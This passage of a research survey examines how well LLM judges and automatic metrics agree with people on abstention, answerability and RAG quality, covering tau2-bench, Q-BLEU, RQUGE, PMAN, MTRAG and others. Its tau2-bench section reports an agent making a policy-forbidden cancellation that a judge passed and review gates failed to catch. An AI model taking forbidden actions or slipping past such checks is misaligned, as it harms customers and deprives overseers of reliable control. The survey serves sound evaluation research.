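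This comparison tests for favouritism, which the search study did not. All three judges labelled the responses of three models from different companies. GPT-5.5 passed both tasks in 52.6% of pairs according to GPT-5.4, 51.2% according to Haiku and 55.2% according to GLM-5, so GPT-5.4 showed no sign of favouring its own family. The choice of judge did affect which model came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by 59.4% to 59.1% under GPT-5.4 but trailed it by 3.7 points under Haiku.

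### Three ways to score a forbidden cancellation

A judge that sees only the final message can't detect a cancellation that the message leaves out. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found that showing the judge the tool calls isn't enough to fix this.

Im used tau2-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. In one episode, a customer wants to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im scored this and 2,159 other episodes in three main ways:

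- **Final-state scoring** compares the database at the end with the correct result for the task.
- **A judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and decides whether the agent succeeded.
- **A write check** compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change.

The judge passed the forbidden cancellation, while both other methods failed it. Across all episodes, the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with final-state scoring only 56.2% of the time. Of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring failed, the judge passed 929.

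To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. Im also tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave both judges the policy document in some runs. Agreement in the table is weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

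| Method | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 82% | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Write check | 77% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 51 | 40 |

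GPT-4.1 mini did barely better than a program that passed every episode, which would agree with people on the task 57% of the time. The model could see the tool calls, and in half of its runs it also had the policy that forbade the change. Conversation length doesn't explain its failures either. In the main experiment, the judge received shortened versions of long conversations, but the figures in the table come from a rerun with the full text, and the results changed little.

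GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without the policy, which made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right.

The write check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the way those episodes were selected guaranteed this result. An episode was one of the 11 if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the benchmark didn't expect, and the write check fails every episode with an unexpected change. The full set of 53 wrong decisions is a fairer test, and the check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

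Final-state scoring can also miss errors because it ignores how the agent reached the result. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues' study of the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the database ended up correct.

Disagreement between the human annotators limited how well any of these methods could match their labels. Before discussion, the two annotators' kappa was 0.686 for the task and 0.477 for the decision to make a change. For policy compliance, it was 0.306 even after a meeting to clarify the criteria. None of the methods in the main comparison did better on policy compliance than a rule that labels every episode compliant. Plain refusals were easier to judge. Of the 22 episodes in which people confirmed that the agent had rightly refused, the judge marked only one as a failure.

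Im also tested a language model as a gate that reviews each change before the agent makes it. Without gates, 11.1% of episodes contained a forbidden change, and adding gates did not significantly reduce that share. In one episode, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of the tool's output, but the gate received only the first 800 characters. The system then ended the conversation without making the change, and the judge that read the transcript passed this episode as well.

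### Which labels are easy to agree on

Across these studies, judges agree with people most on explicit yes/no labels of abstention. They disagree more when the label also requires deciding whether an answer is plausible or whether a policy allows an action. The number of options matters less, as the three-way label for code and the two-way label for plausibility show.

A better predictor seems to be whether the response itself contains the evidence for the label. Someone can usually tell from a response alone whether it gives a specific name or declines to. A judge deciding whether an airline should have cancelled a reservation needs to read the policy, find the relevant facts in a long conversation and apply the policy to them. People find such questions hard too. Annotators' kappa with each other was 0.306 for policy compliance, far below the minimum of 0.865 for the agents' final messages.

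In the search study, agreement was only 84%, even though the label was an explicit yes or no. Its definition of abstention covers "essential caveats" as well as plain refusals, so the judge and the annotator had to decide how much of a caveat counts as abstention. A yes/no question removes that difficulty only if the instructions specify how to label hedged answers.

### Do judges detect too much abstention?

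The studies with a plain abstention label make it look as though they do:

| Study | Responses | Agreement | False alarms | Missed abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 200 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, researchers | 200 | 98% | 4 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, outside annotators | 80 | 97.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Dasu and colleagues, refusals only | 138 | 97.8% | 3 | 0 |
| Xie and colleagues | 100 | 84% | 10 | 6 |

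Together, these judges raised 18 false alarms and missed 7 abstentions. If both errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

But the pattern disappears when the earlier studies are added. As a judge for *AbstentionBench*, GPT-4o raised 2 false alarms and missed 14 abstentions. On the toxin requests, it raised 2 and missed 10. With those results, the totals are 22 false alarms and 31 misses. The wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the search study adapted the *AbstentionBench* prompt and its judge had more false alarms than misses.

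The kind of borderline response in each sample may explain more. Agents often complete a task and add a warning, which is easy to mistake for an abstention. Refusals of dangerous requests are often indirect and easy to miss. A judge could make both errors and appear to overcount or undercount abstentions depending on which responses it received.

The judges in the customer-service study were biased in yet another way. GPT-4.1 mini tended to approve whatever the agent had done, including forbidden changes and the legitimate order change that the gate had blocked. Because the biases differ between studies, subtracting a fixed number of points from every measured abstention rate would make some results worse.

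A false alarm raises a system's abstention recall if the question is unanswerable and its over-abstention rate if the question is answerable.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

The scores in the last table, 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84% for GPT-4o-mini, can't be compared directly because the two judges labelled different responses. The mix of responses alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of plain responses and 60% of hedged ones. It would agree with people 97% of the time on a sample with 5% hedged responses, but 83% of the time on a sample with 40% hedged responses.

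The human labels also differ, because the search study relied on one annotator while *AbstentionBench* used the consensus of three. A judge that is right 90% of the time and an annotator who is right 93% of the time will agree on about 84% of yes/no labels if their errors are independent. The judge in the search study could therefore be as accurate as the *AbstentionBench* judge, which matched the consensus labels 88% of the time.

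Chance also adds uncertainty, since a judge that matches people on 84 of 100 responses could plausibly have a true agreement rate anywhere from 75% to 91%. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is much more certain, because both judges labelled the same 277 responses with the same prompt and Liu and colleagues compared their labels with the same human votes. But those responses were agents' final messages, and either judge might do better or worse on short factual answers.

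## How are metrics of a question's answerability checked?

Judging whether an abstention was right requires deciding whether the question was answerable. People or automatic methods can decide this, and researchers check the automatic methods against human judgement much as they check detectors. But researchers have used "answerability" for several properties, and human ratings of one don't validate a metric of another.

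### Questions with words missing

Metrics named "answerability" go back to question generation, in which software writes questions about a text, a database or an image. Researchers usually scored such questions by their word overlap with a question written by a person. Overlap doesn't measure whether people can answer the question, as Nema and Khapra (2018) show with an example in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*. For the human question "Who was the director of Titanic?", the fragment "Who was the director of?" scores 81.9 on a version of BLEU, a standard overlap score. "Director of Titanic?" scores only 36.8, although it is the one people can answer.

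They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD (Wikipedia passages), WikiMovies (a film database) and VQA (images). They damaged the questions by removing function words such as "the", names, or other content words, or by changing the question word. Twenty-five annotators rated the damaged questions from 1 (all important information missing) to 5 (all present), with two annotators per question. BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words, had almost no correlation with the ratings (Pearson coefficients of 0.065 on SQuAD, −0.020 on WikiMovies and −0.086 on VQA).

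Their own metric counts matches separately for names, other content words, question words and function words. For each type *i*, *c* is the number of words that match the original question, *l* the number in the damaged question and *r* the number in the original:

- *P* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / *lᵢ* and *R* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / *rᵢ*
- Answerability = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)
- Q-BLEU = *δ* × Answerability + (1 − *δ*) × BLEU

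The weights *w* add up to 1, and *δ* sets the balance between answerability and plain overlap. Nema and Khapra chose the values that made the metric best match the human ratings of 300 questions per dataset, then tested it on the rest. The table gives the results for the version based on single words.

| | SQuAD | WikiMovies | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of names | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Weight of other content words | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
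| Weight of question words | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Weight of function words | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| *δ* | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with people, BLEU-1 | 0.167 | 0.179 | −0.025 |
| Correlation with people, Q-BLEU-1 | 0.258 | 0.828 | 0.405 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.823 | 0.934 | 0.842 |

The new metric comes close to human agreement on the film questions but is far below it on SQuAD. The weights don't transfer between sources. With the WikiMovies weights, the answerability term is about 0.87 for "Director of Titanic?" and 0.44 for "Who was the director of?". With the VQA weights, the values are 0.73 and 0.95, so the question without a film title scores higher. Anyone who reuses the formula on a new kind of source needs some human ratings from that source to set the weights.

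Seeing the source also affected the annotators' ratings. Nema and Khapra showed it to them in a first trial. Annotators who saw a picture of a cat drinking milk filled in the missing word in "What is the drinking?" and rated the question answerable. Nema and Khapra considered this a bias and hid the sources from then on.

Withholding the source made sense for judging whether a question is complete, but a system that answers from documents has the source and can use it to fill gaps. Their own training experiment shows the effect. Removing names from SQuAD's training questions lowered a question-answering model's F1 only from 76.5 to 73.8, the smallest drop caused by any of the four kinds of damage, although Q-BLEU rated those questions the worst. On WikiMovies, where the question itself has to identify the film or person, the same damage cut the share of correct answers from 76.5% to 18%.

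### Letting a model try the question

Q-BLEU penalises a good question that is worded differently from the human one. *RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) therefore does not use the human question. A question-answering model reads the passage and answers the generated question, and a second model scores from 1 to 5 how well that answer matches the intended one. In one example, changing "East-Central Europe" to "West-Central Europe" in a question means it no longer fits the passage. Its normalised BLEU score is still 0.80, but its RQUGE score is 0.

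Three annotators rated 600 generated questions. A question counted as fully answerable only if it was complete and consistent with the intended answer.

| Correlation with rated answerability | SQuAD | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-BLEU (Pearson) | 0.296 | 0.502 | 0.138 |
| RQUGE (Pearson) | 0.688 | 0.781 | 0.400 |
| RQUGE (Spearman) | 0.388 | 0.564 | 0.366 |

RQUGE did worst on MS MARCO, the only one of these datasets that its question-answering model had not trained on. The MS MARCO answers were also long, so the cause of the drop is unclear. RQUGE looks weaker by rank correlation than by Pearson correlation. On SQuAD, the older metric BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.383, almost the same as RQUGE's. RQUGE probably separates very bad questions from acceptable ones well but adds little to ranking the rest.

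Metrics of answerability can miss false premises. RQUGE gave "how long is a full moon" 4.95 out of 5, while the annotators gave it the lowest possible rating because the passage explains that a full moon is an instant. A model that returns the expected answer despite a false premise makes the question look answerable.

Wang, Funakoshi and Okumura (2023), in *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation*, replaced RQUGE's two models with one prompt. Their metric, PMAN, has GPT-4 answer the question, compare its answer with the intended one and reply "YES" or "NO". PMAN also works for yes/no questions, which RQUGE's model can't answer by copying from the passage. It also measures answerability separately from fluency, whereas RQUGE combines the two.

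PMAN was right on 94% of ordinary questions in an easy test, where the unanswerable ones came from unrelated passages. On 100 questions written by software, it matched human judgement on 88. It labelled 47 of the 48 answerable questions as answerable, but also 11 of the 52 unanswerable ones, so it would have given an answerability rate of 58%, compared with the 48% people found. Results also depend heavily on the underlying model. Without the instruction to answer first, GPT-3.5 labelled only one of 50 answerable yes/no questions as answerable.

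PMAN still ranked four question generators in the same order as people did. People judged 33%, 40%, 69% and 97% of the generators' questions answerable, and the corresponding PMAN figures were 41%, 42%, 76% and 97%. BLEU-4 ranked the generator with the most answerable questions last.

*Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third metric, NACo, which combines answerability with naturalness and complexity. A language model answers the question step by step, and the answerability score is the word overlap between its answer and the intended one. The number of reasoning steps measures complexity. Annotators rated 384 questions based on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining two passages. The Pearson correlation with rated answerability was 0.78 for NACo with GPT-4o, 0.67 for RQUGE and 0.17 for Q-BLEU.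 With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, NACo reached only 0.66, so its lead over RQUGE depends on a strong model.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to fix RQUGE's preference for simple questions. RQUGE gave an average of 0.84 to questions that needed only one passage and 0.77 to human-written questions that needed two. NACo reversed the order, with averages of 0.80 and 0.85. One-passage questions are still answerable, so NACo's complexity score corrects a fault other than misjudged answerability. The low scores for harder questions are more worrying for abstention, because they suggest that RQUGE can score a question as unanswerable merely because the model fails to answer it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that NACo has the same limitation. Should-abstain labels based on such scores would reward a system for declining hard questions that it ought to answer.

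### Exam questions for search results

Information retrieval researchers do the reverse and use fixed questions to score texts. In *EXAM++*, Farzi and Dietz (2024) had GPT-3.5 write ten exam questions for each subtopic of a search query. A smaller model, FLAN-T5-large, then rated from 0 to 5 how well each retrieved passage answered each question. A search system scores well if its passages answer many of the questions, or if many of its passages answer at least one of them well.

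They compared the resulting rankings with an official one from TREC, a long-running series of search competitions in which human assessors judge the passages. The best version reached a Spearman correlation of 0.980. Agreement on individual passages was much lower. The grades matched the assessors' judgements for 4,355 of 6,352 passages (69%), a kappa of 0.38. In *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems* (Farzi and Dietz, 2024), the same method had a rank correlation of 0.974 and a kappa of 0.25 on another TREC collection.

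The near-perfect ranking also depended on a cutoff that counted only passages with a grade of 5. When Farzi and Dietz used questions from school textbooks with the same cutoff and scoring formula, the correlation fell to 0.435. Counting passages with any grade from 1 upwards raised it to 0.710. They suggest that the textbook questions are harder, so few passages earn a high grade. They needed the official ranking to know which cutoff to use.

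The assessors judged whether a passage was relevant to the search, not whether it answered a particular exam question. In one published example of this difference, the model gave a passage 4 out of 5 for a question about the main components of the epidermis. The passage describes the epidermis as the outer layer of skin, which keeps fluids in and bacteria out, but names none of its components. Such leniency may not change a ranking, but a system that had only this passage should decline the question, so the grade would be a poor label for whether to abstain.

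### Does the context contain enough?

For RAG systems, the most useful way to judge answerability is to ask whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The rater doesn't need to know the right answer, and the answer the context supports may be wrong.

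They also set rules for ambiguous cases. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Using such rules, they labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand and tested several automatic raters. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

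| Rater | Needs the right answer | Sufficient contexts rejected (of 62) | Insufficient contexts accepted (of 53) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example in the prompt | No | 4 | 4 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 8 | 7 | 87.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 4 | 10 | 87.8% |
| TRUE-NLI, which checks whether the text supports the answer | Yes | 17 | 3 | 82.6% |
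| Search for the answer in the text | Yes | 15 | 7 | 80.9% |

The two methods that need the reference answer reject many sufficient contexts. For example, if two people share a name and the reference answer is about one while the context describes the other, the context still supports a plausible answer, but these methods reject it. Gemini avoids this problem, and adding one example to the prompt removed about half of its errors. With 115 test pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

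Joren and colleagues then ran the Gemini rater on the questions labelled answerable by the creators of MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take two to four steps. The rater found the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. At the error rate in the table, it would have wrongly rejected only about 6% of sufficient contexts. Either many of MuSiQue's labels are wrong or the rater is much stricter on these questions. The 115 hand-labelled pairs came from four other datasets, so they can't show which explanation is right.

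A system need not always abstain when its context is insufficient. Leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient context, partly from what they had learned in training. Whether such answers are acceptable depends on if the application lets a system use that knowledge.

A model used as a rater may label an incomplete context sufficient because it can fill in the missing fact from memory, as human raters can. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) addresses this by removing every question that GPT-4o can answer without any context.

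Agreement is lower when the context consists of instructions rather than facts. *SkillPager* (2026) selects the parts of an agent's written instructions needed for a given request, and a judge decides whether the selection contains the necessary steps, parameters and constraints. The judge matched human labels on 79 of 96 pairs (82%, kappa 0.646). It voted three times on each pair, and matched human labels on 41 of the 48 pairs with unanimous votes and 38 of the 48 with split votes.

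*Knowing When to Stop* (2025) uses the known location of the answer in a document instead of raters. Every chunk of text before the one containing the answer counts as insufficient, and that chunk and all later ones count as sufficient. This method takes little effort and is consistent, but it assumes that nobody could have worked out the answer earlier, for instance from a paraphrase that the dataset's creators didn't mark.

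### Reading answerability from inside a model

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a sign of unanswerability in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones at several layers and positions, which gave a set of candidate directions. They kept the direction that, when added to the activations, most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable". They score a new question by projecting its activations onto that direction, and classify it as unanswerable if the score is above a threshold.

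They tested two models on four benchmarks, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Thresholds set on one benchmark often failed on another, as these results for Llama 3 8B show:

| Direction from | Tested on | Threshold | Unanswerable questions detected | Answerable questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | Original | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | Reset | 76.7% | 22.8% |
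| MuSiQue | SQuAD | Original | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | Reset | 78.1% | 13.0% |

With the original threshold, the direction derived from SQuAD flags nearly everything in MuSiQue, while the direction derived from MuSiQue flags very little in SQuAD. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled questions from the new benchmark, both worked about as well as a direction derived from that benchmark. The scores already separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but each benchmark needed a different threshold. Other failures to transfer have other causes. Resetting the threshold helped less on a dataset of questions that rest on a false premise, where F1 scores stayed between 59% and 62%.

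### When the labels themselves are wrong

Lavi and colleagues also read 100 questions that their method had misclassified, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. They judged the benchmark's label to be wrong in 26 cases. They used GPT-4o mini to label whether responses abstained, and found no errors in the 50 labels they checked.

Eleven of the 26 wrong labels were among the 25 supposedly unanswerable items from Natural Questions, probably because of how Slobodkin and colleagues built this version of the dataset. To make a question unanswerable, they replaced the passage containing the answer with the most similar other paragraph from the same article, but sometimes that paragraph also answers the question. For example, one item labelled "unanswerable" asks where in the body the ileum is, and the passage describes it as the last part of the small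 intestine.

These errors limit how well any system can score. The method disagreed with the label on 17% to 20% of the items labelled unanswerable in Natural Questions. If 11 in 25 of those labels were wrong, at least 7% to 9% of all the "unanswerable" labels are wrong, and a system that never made a mistake would have an abstention recall of at most about 92%. Similarly, it would appear to over-abstain on about 6% of the items labelled answerable. These estimates are rough because each rests on 25 items. The label error rates are also minimums, because Lavi and colleagues read only items where their method disagreed with the label and so missed any wrong label it agreed with.

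Human annotation produces different errors, because people disagree about whether a document answers a question. Buchmann and colleagues use a rule based on the original Natural Questions. A question with up to three annotators counts as unanswerable only if none of them found an answer, and one with more than three counts as unanswerable if at most one did. If two of five annotators found an answer, the question therefore counts as answerable, although a majority vote would make it unanswerable.

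There is a good reason to favour the minority. Someone can easily overlook an answer in a long document, whereas an annotator who marks a passage has at least found something. But the rule has a cost, and its size depends on the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator independently overlooks an existing answer 30% of the time and reports an answer where there is none 10% of the time:

| Share of questions mislabelled | Three annotators | Five annotators |
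|---|---|---|
| Answerable, majority vote | 22% | 16% |
| Answerable, Natural Questions rule | 3% | 3% |
| Unanswerable, majority vote | 3% | 1% |
| Unanswerable, Natural Questions rule | 27% | 8% |

With three annotators, the rule would label more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions as answerable, so a system that rightly declined to answer them would appear to over-abstain. Others who had the individual votes could apply a different rule, or check whether a system appears to over-abstain mostly on questions that divided the annotators.

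## Do quality scores that include abstention follow human preferences?

A company choosing between two systems usually wants one score that covers both answers and abstentions. Someone has to decide how much credit "I don't know" gets, and that decision can determine which system ranks higher. Researchers can test such a score by asking people which of two responses they prefer and checking whether the preferred response usually scores higher. They learn little about abstention from this test unless it includes many questions where abstaining is appropriate.

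### Why answer scores misread "I don't know"

Most quality scores for RAG systems compare a response with a reference answer, with the documents, or with both. Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, use three such scores to grade responses in 110 conversations about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government websites and technical documentation:

- The *algorithmic score* combines three measures of overlap. Two compare the response with the reference answer, one by meaning and one by shared phrases. The third compares it with the documents.
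- For the *judge score*, four language models rate the response from 1 to 10 against the reference answer and the documents, and the median rating counts.
- The *faithfulness score*, from a software library called Ragas, measures how far the documents support the response. It needs no reference answer.

Suppose a vet's chatbot answers from a leaflet on prednisone that doesn't mention prices, and an owner asks what a month's supply costs. "The leaflet doesn't give a price" is the right reply, but no sentence in the leaflet supports it, and it shares hardly any words with the reference answer "I do not have specific information". The invented answer "Prednisone, given once a day with food, costs about $15 a month" uses words from the leaflet, so it can match the leaflet better than the correct reply does.

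Katsis and colleagues measured the problem on MTRAG's 55 unanswerable questions. They scored the reference responses, which people had checked and corrected, alongside responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The last column shows the scores corrected for abstention.

| Responses | Faithfulness | Judge score | Algorithmic score | All three, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
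| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The two models declined only about one question in five, yet their uncorrected faithfulness scores were slightly higher than those of the reference responses. The judge score did put the reference responses first, but it still gave the models about two thirds of full marks for responses that mostly should have been abstentions. (The reference responses also had an unfair advantage on the judge and algorithmic scores, which compared them with themselves.)

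### How MTRAG scores an abstention

The correction starts with a detector. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and the response and decides whether the response reports a lack of information, with "yes", "no" and "partial" as the possible labels. The final score depends on this label and on whether the documents answer the question. Here are four invented cases, one for each combination:

| Owner's question | Reply | Quality score | Final score |
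|---|---|---|---|
| Dose for a 12 kg dog (in the leaflet) | "60 mg" | 0.9 | 0.9 (kept) |
| Dose for a 12 kg dog (in the leaflet) | "I don't have that information." | 0.2 | 0 |
| Monthly cost (not in the leaflet) | "About $15." | 0.6 | 0 |
| Monthly cost (not in the leaflet) | "The leaflet doesn't give a price." | 0.2 | 1 |

A "partial" label has the same effect as a "no". That seems sensible when the documents answer part of the question. In one MTRAG task, a user asks how many films Doctor Strange appears in, and the passages name several films but give no total. The reference response says that it has no exact count and lists some of the films, and a response like this keeps its quality score. The rule is harsher when a question has no answer at all. "The leaflet gives no price, but generic steroids are usually cheap" would probably score 0, the same as a made-up figure. The nine hedged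 replies from the *MARO* pipeline would probably score 0 too, if the detector called them partial.

After the correction, every response to an unanswerable question scores either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of responses that the detector labelled "yes". This is why the three scores agree in the last column of the table. A score of 0.20 means 11 abstentions out of 55, and the reference responses' 0.87 means 48. So seven of the responses that people had approved for unanswerable questions were not labelled "yes". The detector may have misclassified them, or they may contain hedges. In either case, a system that reproduced every reference response would score 0 on those seven questions.

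The effect of the fixed values also depends on the scale of the quality score. Let *p* be the chance that the documents answer a question and *s* the score a system can expect for answering an answerable question. Answering then scores *p* × *s* on average and declining scores 1 − *p*, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below 1 / (1 + *s*). On fully answerable questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.48 on the algorithmic score and 0.81 on the judge score, so it would do best to decline when *p* is below 68% under the algorithmic score and below 55% under the judge score. The user's needs are the same in both cases, but the algorithmic score gives lower marks to good answers, which makes an abstention worth relatively more.

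Katsis and colleagues also report "answerability accuracy", which measures how often a system's choice to answer or decline fits the question. It has the weakness of plain accuracy described earlier. Only about 55 of the 426 questions in that comparison were unanswerable, so a system that never declined would score 87%. Mixtral 8x22B declined none of the unanswerable questions and scored 86%, while Llama 3.1 70B declined 24 of them and scored only 78%. The published figures imply that Llama also declined roughly 63 answerable questions, so its low score is arguably fair, but Mixtral's high score is misleading because the model never declined when it should have.

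### What the human study tested

For the human study, Katsis and colleagues chose five conversations from each of the four domains. This gave 159 tasks, each with a question and the conversation before it. Three annotators per task rated the reference response and the responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, without knowing which was which. They gave each response 1 to 4 points for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness, and also compared the responses in pairs. On tasks whose questions the documents answered at least partly, the reference responses had a win rate of 59.3%, compared with 47.8% for GPT-4o and 47.4% for Llama.

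The annotators' high agreement, 90% to 96% for the four qualities, is probably weak evidence that they could tell a good response from a very good one. Three ratings counted as agreement if they were identical, or if two matched and the third was one point away, so annotators who used only the ratings 3 and 4 would always agree, even if they chose at random. Most individual ratings probably were 3s and 4s, since the averages ranged from 3.5 to 4.0.

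Katsis and colleagues then calculated how closely five automatic scores followed the win rate, using Spearman correlations weighted to correct for imbalances in the data:

| Score | Compares with a reference answer | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | Yes | 0.33 |
| Algorithmic score | Yes | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness | No | 0.01 |
| Answer relevance | No | −0.03 |
| General quality judge | No | −0.17 |

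Even the highest of these is weak, and the top two, 0.33 and 0.24, may be inflated. In a separate analysis of the four qualities, Katsis and colleagues left out the reference responses because they automatically come first on any score that compares responses with the reference. They mention no such exclusion for the win rate. If the reference responses were included there, both figures are higher partly because people liked those responses.

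The low correlations have different causes. The answer relevance metric has a model guess the question from the response, which fails for follow-up questions such as "its address?" that make no sense alone. The general quality judge favoured text written by models. The faithfulness metric correlated well with the annotators' ratings of faithfulness, so it roughly measures that quality, but faithfulness apparently had little to do with which response people chose.

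None of this tests the scores for unanswerable questions, where an invented answer gets 0 and an abstention gets 1. The documents at least partly answered 152 of the 159 tasks, leaving at most seven unanswerable ones, with 21 responses between them. Katsis and colleagues looked at these few and found that annotators liked Llama least, because it still made up answers. That supports ranking an invented answer below an abstention, but it doesn't show how large the gap should be. An abstention that earns a 1 counts for more than the average reference response, which got 0.87 on the algorithmic score. People might agree that a plain "I don't know" deserves that much, or they might prefer a reply that also explains where to look.

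The study also provides little evidence for or against scoring needless abstention as zero, since that evidence depends on how often GPT-4o and Llama declined answerable questions in the sample. The detector's published accuracy of "over 97%" comes from the same responses, which covered so few unanswerable tasks that a detector might well have scored above 90% without ever reporting an abstention.

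### A new judge and a score for vague questions

Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) followed up with 666 harder tasks in *MTRAG-UN*. Unanswerable and partly answerable questions make up 28% of them, compared with 15% in MTRAG, so the values assigned to abstentions affect the total more. They replaced GPT-4o-mini with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and repeated the correlation analysis from the first study. The correlations with human judgement stayed about the same or improved slightly.

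This is a useful check on the replacement, but it reuses the design of the earlier analysis, so it adds no evidence about unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS-120B also ranked first among the 13 models in the new test. When the models received the right passages, its lead over the runner-up was 0.08 on the judge score but only 0.01 on the algorithmic score. The larger lead may reflect real quality that overlap measures miss, and taking the median of four judges limits how much any one judge can raise its own score. The human ratings can't show whether the larger lead is justified, because they cover only GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

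The new benchmark also includes underspecified questions, like the one about the dose for a dog of unknown weight, for which neither an answer nor "I don't know" is right. Rosenthal and colleagues leave these questions out of the other scores and use GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether the response asks for clarification. Under the strict instructions it is given, "I can't answer because I don't have your location" doesn't count, because it doesn't ask for the location.

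The judge was right on 77 of 80 responses (96.2%), so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 99%. The responses came from Llama 4 and from GPT-OSS-120B itself. The result validates the label, but not the assumption that people always want a question back. For a query with two or three possible meanings, the reference responses in MTRAG-UN briefly answer each one and then ask which the user meant. A response that gave the same answers without the final question would fail under the judge's instructions, although many users would already have what they needed.

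### Correlations on one company's questions

Companies often pick a ready-made metric and hope that it suits their documents. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested metrics from four software libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a French-language system that answers questions about a telecoms business. Employees wrote 96 questions from internal documents, 15 of which the documents can't answer. The system retrieved five passages per question and GPT-3.5 wrote the response. Two raters then scored each response:

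| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but with too little useful information or too much unimportant information |
| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference contains the answer |
| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off topic |

The raters' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with each other, and Brabant used their average as the human score. RAGChecker's metrics for the response correlated very strongly with this average, and METEOR, an old measure of word overlap, did surprisingly well. Faithfulness metrics, which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly.

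The rubric and MTRAG rank needless abstention differently. The rubric scores it one point above a wrong answer. MTRAG gives it 0 but lets a wrong answer to an answerable question keep its quality score, so the wrong answer can score higher. Neither study shows which order users prefer. Brabant's raters had to follow the rubric, so a metric that matches their scores on this point reproduces the rubric author's ranking, which the raters may not share.

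The 15 unanswerable questions are not analysed separately, although they could greatly affect the correlations. Suppose people give a third of the 81 answerable questions a score of 2, a third a 4 and a third a 5, and a metric gives exactly the same scores. On the other 15, the system correctly says "I don't know", which people score 5 and the metric scores 1 because it finds no overlap. The correlation across all 96 questions is then 0.45, even though the metric matches people's scores on every answerable question. A reader who saw only the 0.45 would probably reject the metric, although scoring the abstentions separately would fix the problem.

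A high correlation can mislead too. RAGChecker's "claim recall" measures whether the retrieved passages contain the facts in the reference answer. Its correlation with the human scores was close to 0.7, although it doesn't take the response into account. The share of relevant words that the system retrieved, a more direct measure of the search, had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant doubts that good retrieval alone could explain the 0.7 and suggests that claim recall partly reflects how easy a question is. A metric that measured only question difficulty would also correlate with human scores, because easy questions get better responses, but it would give every system the same score and so couldn't be used to choose between them.

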